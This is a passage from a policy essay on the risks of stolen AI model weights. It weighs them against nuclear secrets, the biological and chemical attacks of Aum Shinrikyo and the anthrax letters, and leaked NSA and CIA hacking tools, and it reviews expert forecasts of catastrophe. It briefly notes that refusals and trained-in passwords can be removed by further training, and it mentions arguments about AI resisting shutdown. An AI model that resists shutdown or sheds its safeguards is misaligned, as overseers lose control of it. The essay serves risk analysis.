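Encryption is the closest equivalent that model weights could have. A company can scramble the files and keep the secret key inside special chips, so that a thief who copied only the files could not use them. It could also make the chips require a new key every few hours, so that a captured data centre would soon stop working. That would be very useful against hostile capture, although the captors could use the model until the key expired.

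But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. An attacker who copies the decrypted weights, or steals the key along with the encrypted ones, has a complete model with no lock on it. RAND recommends confidential computing, which is meant to protect the weights while the model runs and would be a strong lock if it worked reliably at every site. A password trained into the model would be a much weaker lock, since a thief could probably remove it with further training, just as they could remove the model's refusals.

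Neither kind of lock stops the people who hold the codes, which is a good reason to divide a model's keys among several people.

### Whether AI chips play the part of uranium

Model weights, like bomb designs, are easy to copy, but the Soviet Union still had years of work to do after Klaus Fuchs passed it a stolen design. Weights are a finished product, so a thief needs only the means to run them. The techniques AI companies use to build their models are more like what Fuchs stole, because a rival needs its own chips and training runs to benefit from them.

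| | Nuclear designs | Weapon-usable material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner keep the original? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does the thief still need? | Uranium, factories and years of work | Enough of it, a design and a skilled team | Chips and engineers |
| How might the owner notice? | By catching the spy | By checking the stock | By spotting the transfer |
| How long does it stay valuable? | Decades | Centuries or longer | Usually months |

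That leaves AI chips as the obvious counterpart to uranium. The comparison works fairly well for a state that wants to run millions of copies of a stolen model or train better ones. Advanced chips are scarce, few companies can make them, and a government can watch for very large data centres. China's shortage of chips limits what it could do with a stolen model, much as a shortage of uranium held back the Soviet Union even after Fuchs supplied the bomb design.

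The uranium monopoly did not last, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people had a reason to look for it. The Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany within a year of the war. China can similarly get around export controls on advanced chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or learning to make them. But chip controls have one advantage over Groves's control of uranium, which is that chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, while uranium keeps forever. A country that depends on imported chips therefore has to keep finding ways around the controls.

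The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material mostly fails for a terrorist group. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of uranium, but running a model requires only enough chips to hold it. One server with eight chips can run a model the size of Kimi K3. Millions of people use AI chips for ordinary work, anyone can rent them by the hour, and they give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Restricting chips could greatly limit a state with a stolen model, but it would do very little to stop a small group that needed only one copy.

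## Biological and chemical attacks by small groups and insiders

A small group with a running copy of a stolen model would still have to make and use a weapon. Historians know of very few groups or individuals who have seriously tried to kill large numbers of people with germs or poison gas. The richest of them, a Japanese cult, spent years on biological weapons and apparently hurt nobody with them. The most skilled was probably a US government scientist, who may not have meant to kill many people.

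### A cult with its own scientists

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive, and later decided that the cult should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces this change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. It had bought a Russian military helicopter and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

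Asahara picked doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities as his closest aides, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work on viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria, so his research background was a poor fit.

The cult's first biological project, in 1990, was botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and letters from the cult's former leaders, estimated that the cult made about 450 tonnes of liquid. Mice given the liquid stayed healthy, but members still sprayed it from trucks near parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but had no symptoms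 of poisoning.

In 1993 the cult sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's subway attack two years later.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with the right strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow the organism, then exposed its own members, then failed to spread it well enough to hurt many other people. The work also suffered because it stopped and restarted partly on Asahara's whims. Asahara's explanation for the failures was that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

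### The sarin attacks

Aum had much more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against it, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush. The attack killed 13 people, and a 14th died of the after-effects in 2020. ABC News reports that more than 6,000 people were sickened. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* (2020), by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives a figure of more than 5,800 injured, which includes only people who received official benefits.

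Nearly 1,000 people needed hospital treatment, some for only a few hours. If an AI model had materially helped, the attack would probably have counted as a catastrophe under California's law. The attack killed far fewer people than the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who killed nearly 3,000 without any unusual weapon. Simpler methods have usually been the better choice for terrorists who want to kill, which is one reason so few have tried biological weapons.

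The subway attack could have been much worse. The cult had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but an accident had closed it the previous summer. The cult had also tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. It attacked when it did because it knew the police were planning a raid.

Police had disrupted the cult's weapons programme before, without knowing that it existed. In 1990 officers arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not return to biological weapons in earnest until 1992. Otherwise the police left the cult alone for long enough to learn from its mistakes. Danzig's team thought the cult's persistence was the key to its success with sarin, according to Fox News' *Study*.

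### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) shows how much disruption a few letters caused. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed for more than three years.

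The FBI investigated the anthrax letters for seven years. Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, was a publicly known person of interest for part of that time, but the FBI eventually cleared him. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had prepared and posted the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

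The scientific part of that evidence is weaker than the Justice Department suggested. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic tests were consistent with this but did not prove it. The council's committee also could not tell how skilled the sender was, because it was unsure how the sender had prepared the spores. It thought the work might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anthrax* (2014) criticised the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its results. Neither review took a position on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as the unusual hours he spent in the laboratory just before each mailing.

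Even if Ivins was innocent, the sender was probably an insider of some kind. The spores belonged to a strain that the army laboratory had kept since 1981 and shared with other laboratories, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it.

A stolen AI model would have been little help to someone like Ivins, who already had the training, the equipment and permission to use both. He also probably did not want to cause mass death. Prosecutors suggested that he feared his life's work would fail unless something unexpected happened, and the letters to the media told their readers to take penicillin.

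### Warning signs about insiders

A court-ordered panel found that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from the clearance he needed for access to anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*. He had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found similar failures in many other organisations. They cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Detection is harder than this figure implies, because many employees who worry their colleagues never sabotage anything. Even so, the finding suggests that an AI company should make it easy to report concerns and give somebody the job of following them up.

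Bunn and Sagan also describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Robbers took the managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them steal £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part in the plot, but a court acquitted him.) Anthropic similarly requires two people to approve access to weights. This is a good defence against one corrupt employee, but a much weaker one against a gang or a foreign service willing to threaten two honest employees. A company therefore also needs limits on copying that no two employees can lift.

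After the anthrax letters, two expert panels decided against monitoring scientists who handle dangerous pathogens as intrusively as people who handle nuclear weapons (Culp, 2013).

### What the Soviet Union built and hid

The Soviet biological programme was far larger than anything a small group has attempted. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, as saying that it employed about 70,000 people. Some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. Aum's attacks were the work of an inner circle of roughly a dozen people. Alibek's totals are one defector's figures, but even a tenth of that workforce would have been far larger than Aum's.

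The programme was also illegal for much of its life. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972 while beginning a massive expansion of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The treaty took effect in March 1975. The first major defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, left in October 1989, and Alibek followed in 1992, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). The Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for more than 14 years before a senior insider told the West about it.

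Western governments had suspicions. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect. Even inside the programme, people knew only parts of it. According to a National Defense University paper, some of what historians know about the military's plans comes from Biopreparat scientists, who heard it from army colleagues in relaxed moments.

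A state that could hide tens of thousands of weapons workers for that long could also hide a stolen AI model. The theft might stay secret until a defector revealed it, possibly years later.

The Soviet case is more reassuring about intent. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used these weapons in its later wars. After it collapsed, thousands of trained weapons scientists lost their pay or jobs, and Western governments worried that some would sell their skills. Nobody has publicly tied any of them to a terrorist attack. This fits Amodei's argument that people with the skill to cause a plague rarely want to. But the Soviet state had selected and vetted these scientists, and a stolen model would help whoever had it.

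### Why instructions were not enough

Many specialists attribute the failures of biological terrorism to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words. For example, someone who has grown bacteria for years notices when a culture looks wrong. Written instructions usually leave this knowledge out, often because the writer doesn't realise that the reader needs it.

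Danzig thinks hands-on skill matters much more in biology than in chemistry. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said when launching the Aum study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. That would explain why the same cult, with the same leader and money, succeeded with sarin and failed with anthrax. But Aum may simply have had better chemists than biologists, and one group is too few to tell which explanation is right.

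The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument from individuals to organisations in a 2014 book. A weapons programme needs people with different skills to work together for years, share their failures and stay in their jobs. Secrecy makes all of this harder. The Soviet Union needed years to make a process from one site work at another, even though it could send the documents and the people.

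The barrier gets lower over time. Suppliers turn difficult laboratory procedures into kits and services, and people film themselves performing others. Five beginners finished the core laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues' study without AI, a sign of how far the barrier has already fallen.

### What a model would have to supply

A stolen model could make up for missing experience only if much of the knowledge that specialists call tacit can be put into words but hasn't been written down. An experienced colleague can often look at a failed experiment and say what probably went wrong, and a model could plausibly learn to do the same from a photograph or a description. Manual skills would still take time to learn, because the model can't practise for the user.

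The model would also have to be right most of the time, because a beginner can't easily tell good advice from bad. And the user would have to take the advice. Aum's own tests on mice had already shown that the liquid was harmless, but its leader ignored results like that, so it is hard to say how much a better adviser could have helped.

The biggest requirement is breadth, meaning that the model helps with every stage of an attack. In an invented example, a group must get past five obstacles and has a 30% chance with each, so it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If a model raises the chance to 90% for only one obstacle, the group succeeds about once in 140 attempts. If it raises all five chances to just 60%, the group succeeds about once in 13. A model that is fairly useful at every stage could therefore be more dangerous than one that is excellent at a single stage. For the same reason,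 a good score on one kind of biology test is weak evidence about a whole attack.

A stolen model could also help a group keep its plans secret, because the group would need to recruit fewer specialists who might go to the police. Aum killed one member who wanted to leave after learning about a death that the cult had covered up.

If an attack takes years to prepare, the argument that theft in particular raises the risk is weaker. Aum's biological efforts ran, with interruptions, from 1990 to 1995. A model stolen in 2026 would be ahead of freely available ones for perhaps half a year, so a group working at Aum's pace would do most of its work after anyone could download an equally capable model. The theft would matter much more if the model could shorten that work from years to months.

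### Poor odds and many attempts

The usual reply is that a model can be dangerous without turning beginners into experts. If enough people try, slightly improving each one's chances can make it much more likely that someone succeeds. Danzig made a similar point when he compared the risk from groups like Aum to Russian roulette.

With 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raises each attempt's chance to 5 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success rises to 39%. With only two attempts, the same help raises it from 0.2% to 1%. The reply therefore depends on the assumption that many people will try, and so far very few have.

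AI could also increase the number of attempts. Some people who would like to cause mass death presumably don't try because they expect to fail, and a capable model might persuade them, rightly or wrongly, that they could succeed. But more attempts by incompetent people would give the police more chances to notice them. The cult avoided ordinary suppliers of bacteria because it feared its purchases could be traced, and this probably contributed to its failure.

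### How rare the combination has been

Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters. The table shows rough rates for the 36 years from 1990 to 2025, based on this count and two stricter ones. The last column gives the rates statistically compatible with each count, assuming that cases occur independently and the underlying rate never changed.

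| What counts as a case | Known cases | Average rate | Compatible rates (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group or individual kills over 1,000 people with a biological weapon | 0 | None | Anything below once in 10 years |
| A group seeking mass death attacks a city with nerve gas | 1 (Aum) | Once in 36 years | Once in 6 years to once in 1,400 |
| A group or individual makes a biological weapon, or tries to, and spreads it through the air | 2 | Once in 18 years | Once in 5 years to once in 150 |

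People who both want mass death and have the skill to cause it with germs have clearly been very rare. But the absence of such attacks so far is compatible with a rate of one every 15 years or one every 500 years, so the record can support almost any level of worry.

The counts are also uncertain. If Ivins wanted only to frighten people, the number of known airborne attempts at mass killing falls from two to one. A looser definition would add the 1984 attack in Oregon, in which a sect contaminated salad bars to sway a local election and made 751 people ill. Some attempts may be missing. Nobody noticed Aum's spraying in 1990, and it might never have come to light if the cult had stopped there. Near the end of its work, the National Research Council's committee also learned of an alleged terrorist anthrax programme at an undisclosed overseas site, where tests had given inconsistent results.

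There is also little reason to expect the old rate to continue. It comes from decades in which an attacker had to find or become an expert, and AI might change that.

Conclusions drawn from so few cases can become outdated very quickly. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, noted that Aum was the only group that had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents, and argued that its failure showed how hard such an attack was. The article appeared in a July/August journal issue, and the first anthrax letters had been mailed by 18 September of the same year.

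## Stolen government hacking tools

Spy agencies' hacking tools resemble AI models more closely than uranium or anthrax does. They are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals, and they work as soon as someone runs them. The most prized kind is an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a computer. By the end of 2016, thieves had copied large collections of tools from two of the world's best-funded spy agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. Other people then used some of the NSA's tools in attacks that cost billions of dollars.

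### What the Shadow Brokers released

On 13 August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put some NSA tools online and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It released more over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 it gave away its most damaging collection, which included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows.

The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw it exploited was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. In the early years, when the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. Anyone with a stolen copy could ignore such rules,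 just as someone with a model's stolen weights could run it without the developer's filters.

After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Without the early patch, every computer with the flaw would have been open to attack on the day EternalBlue was published. The Shadow Brokers published working exploits, so even a novice could use them.

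### How the tools got out

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Schneier on Security's *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017) describes an early theory that someone found them in 2013 on an outside server the NSA used for operations, then kept them secret for three years. Another possible source is Harold Martin, a contractor who had allegedly taken home almost the whole library of NSA hacking tools. He pleaded guilty to keeping secret material and was sentenced to nine years in prison. But the Shadow Brokers kept posting messages while he was in custody, and no public evidence shows they got the tools from him.

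Many experts suspected Russia. But the tools were worth much more to a government that kept them secret, according to Schneier on Security's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017). Perhaps Russia wanted to warn President Obama not to retaliate for its hacking of the Democratic Party. If so, a state can have political reasons to publish what it stole, and a government with a stolen AI model might not keep it secret.

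Martin's case also weakens the argument that large files are hard to steal. Prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes over the years, roughly 18 times the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per weight.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry began locking people's files and demanding a ransom. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread by itself from one computer to the next. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. They cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

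The attack could have been much worse, but that evening a security researcher registered a web address that WannaCry checked before locking a computer, which turned out to be an off switch. US prosecutors later blamed a North Korean state hacking team, according to the Justice Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

Microsoft's repair had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Health officials had sent urgent alerts in March and April telling hospitals to install it, but had no formal way to check whether hospitals had done so. Most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the repair was available for them free of charge. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* acknowledges that updates can be difficult for organisations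 with complicated systems. A hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an appointment, and an update may stop old medical software from working.

### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 15 weeks after the repair. It started in Ukraine, through an infected update to accounting software, and spread around the world. Although it looked like ransomware, it was built to destroy data. NotPetya used EternalBlue but could also spread with passwords it found on infected machines, so it could infect some updated computers too.

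The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Three victims, a FedEx subsidiary, an American drug manufacturer and a Pennsylvania hospital group, together lost nearly $1 billion. The hospital group lost the use of some of its most important medical systems for about a week, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion (CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*). Much of the harm reached companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption to the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold.

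NotPetya might count as a catastrophe under California's $1 billion threshold if destroyed data and lost business count as property damage. It falls far short of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and nobody has linked either attack to large-scale deaths.

It is also hard to say how much of this cost is due to the theft. Officers from the same Russian unit had already caused blackouts in Ukraine with other tools and would probably have attacked Ukraine again anyway. The NSA's exploit mainly helped NotPetya spread faster and further. The theft mattered more for WannaCry, which spread between organisations mainly through EternalBlue.

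The NSA used EternalBlue for years without a known disaster. The worst damage came later, from two governments that were much less careful about who got hurt.

### A Chinese group that had some tools first

NSA hacking tools also reached outsiders by means other than the Shadow Brokers. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group that used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool for keeping access to a computer, against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. This was more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and a year before they released DoublePulsar. Symantec doesn't say which country the group works for, but other researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

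Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt DoublePulsar from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack, rather than stealing it. There is less evidence that Buckeye got it from a badly protected NSA server or a disloyal insider. Buckeye delivered DoublePulsar with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for so long without anyone noticing.

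The NSA has sometimes kept a flaw secret because it believed nobody else could exploit it. That belief can be risky, since the hacking group Buckeye used one of the flaws that two of the NSA's own exploits also relied on.

Rivals could not capture an AI model's weights this way. An agency that attacks someone with a hacking tool has to send at least part of the tool to the victim's computer, where the victim may capture it. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack sends the victim only the model's output, which a rival could at most use for distillation.

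### The CIA developer who kept a session open

In April 2016 the CIA caught Joshua Schulte, a software developer in its hacking unit, restoring his own access to a project after managers had taken him off it. The agency warned him and ordered that his administrator rights be removed. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one of the servers. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his access, copy the unit's entire archive of tools from the backups and delete hundreds of log files, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

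Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them on 7 March 2017. The leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2020 a jury convicted Schulte only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, but in 2022 another jury convicted him of the theft and the leak. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for offences involving images of child sexual abuse.

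CIA investigators concluded that if a state had taken the tools and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss" (Sen. Ron Wyden's office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*). According to Krebs on Security (2020), the CIA unit that held the tools had no effective controls on removable storage devices, barely monitored what users did, and let anyone on the system see old data indefinitely. It also had no plans for limiting the damage if the tools got out (The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*).

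No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed the CIA leak. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, while the Shadow Brokers published exploits that were ready to use. A leaked model would be more like the Shadow Brokers' release, because the weights are the working product.

The NSA and CIA losses show that an organisation with plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful can still neglect its security, especially when precautions slow down the work. AI companies are under the same pressure. But some AI companies may still be able to keep their secrets, because the CIA unit was badly guarded and a careful company could fix several of the failings there. We also don't know how many other secrets the agencies kept safe, since these losses are only the ones that became public.

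### From a contractor to a Russian broker

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, which develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

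A week later, Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits that may have come from a leaked US government toolkit. Researchers traced it from a spyware vendor's customer to Russian hackers attacking Ukraine, and then to Chinese criminals, according to CyberScoop (2026). Its 23 exploits worked only on iPhones running software released up to December 2023 (Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026)). Prosecutors have not said which exploits Williams sold, as Lawfare points out, so connecting the two cases would be a guess.

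If the researchers are right about where Coruna came from, it spread to people who probably could not have stolen it themselves, much as Khan's centrifuge designs did.

### Whether to keep a flaw secret

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it for spying. For years the NSA mostly made these decisions itself, but in 2014 the Obama administration brought in other agencies. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a 14-page charter for this Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which had been classified. The National Security Council oversees the process. The White House said the charter would improve transparency and accountability, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017).

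*Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (Thompson, 2021) argued that the government had not delivered the transparency it promised. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) also found too little accountability and public trust. The process is only an agreement among agencies, and *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Gaudion, 2021) proposed that the president put it into an executive order.

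There is a deeper disagreement about how many software flaws governments should disclose. After WannaCry, Microsoft called for governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said the government already reported about 90% of the flaws it found. But the other 10% may include the most dangerous flaws, like the one EternalBlue exploited.

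The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that the NSA would have protected many more people by telling Microsoft about the vulnerability five years earlier. This seems right. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch after two months, but over five years most would have updated or replaced their computers. Outsiders can't judge whether the intelligence the NSA gathered in those years was worth the damage.

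### What Microsoft's repair could not do for a model

Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue from working on computers that had it installed. No single patch could stop a stolen model, because the model could look for other flaws and write new exploits for them, as the best models already do in tests.

The developer would still have the original, though, and could use it to find and report the same flaws as the thief. Anthropic has tried something similar, though not in response to a theft. By July 2026 its Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, far more than the maintainers could easily handle, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Even after maintainers write the repairs, users have to install them. WannaCry exploited flaws that Microsoft had already repaired, and a thief with a good model might have hundreds of such flaws to exploit.

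A stolen AI model would go out of date much faster than EternalBlue did. If the early theory about the leak is right, EternalBlue had been out of the NSA's hands for four years when WannaCry used it, and it was still devastating.

Hardware also limits who can use a stolen model. Anyone with an ordinary laptop could run EternalBlue, and WannaCry spread using its victims' own computers. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a server with eight AI chips. This would rule out many amateurs, but North Korea and Russia, which the United States blames for WannaCry and NotPetya respectively, could easily afford one. A group with one server could also use the model to write exploits and sell them to people who have only a laptop.

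## Forecasts and estimates beside nuclear and biological risk

People could add up the losses from the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, but no stolen AI model has caused a catastrophe, so estimates of that risk rely on informed guesses. Researchers have collected many guesses about the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and these often differ by a factor of ten or more. No public forecast isolates the chance of a catastrophe through the theft or seizure of a model.

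### Three dangers in one tournament

The three dangers are easiest to compare in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or global risks in general. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

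The table gives median answers for the period to 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
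| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction through an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. The specialists ranked AI first for both. But there were only about 30 specialists for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens, so one or two people changing their minds could have moved the pathogen median a long way.

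The AI rows mostly cover risks other than theft. The arguments Hadshar summarises concern whether an AI would have a motive to harm people, whether it would resist shutdown, and whether people would give it control of important systems. If a terrorist used a stolen model to make a virus, the resulting harm might belong in the AI row, the pathogen row or both.

### Why the two groups disagreed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, although participants had four months to persuade each other and could win money for doing it well. That is discouraging, because that much discussion should have reduced the disagreement if it had come from one group not knowing some fact.

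Some of the gap may come from who took part, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend months arguing about it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One of the institute's employees expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants. That seems likely, but even a small fraction of the effect on the public would matter for answers below 1%.

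Some of the forecasts can't be scored until 2100, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what others would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for the specialists as a group. But that top fifth was only five people, and predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting a catastrophe.

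The specialists' answers about biological risk are somewhat inconsistent. Their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill hundreds of millions by 2100. The later date explains some of the difference, and accidents might explain more. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a disaster could happen.

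### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave higher figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, meaning extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential. He put it at 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with ours, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined.

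In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord said nuclear risk had risen since his book *The Precipice*, while some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the originals to roughly the nearest factor of ten and didn't think any had moved that far. In a later interview, he still put the total existential risk at one in six, according to The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*.

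Ord's 1 in 10 estimate doesn't cover a thief who orders an obedient model to do something terrible. His remarks about pandemics are more relevant to theft. He said that very few people want to release a plague, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. He thought language models would make the number of people with that ability grow faster unless developers removed the relevant abilities from the models.

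### What forecasters said in 2026

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about the same kind of catastrophe as in 2022. Unlike the 2022 question, the new one specified how fast AI would progress by 2030.

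The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, respectively. In the rapid case, the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

Both groups considered smaller disasters much more likely. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. The death threshold is close to the one in California's definition of a catastrophe. Most expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower.

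Amodei's greatest fear about states is authoritarianism, which a count of deaths doesn't measure. The experts gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast covers any route to authoritarianism, so a stolen model would at most be one contributor among many.

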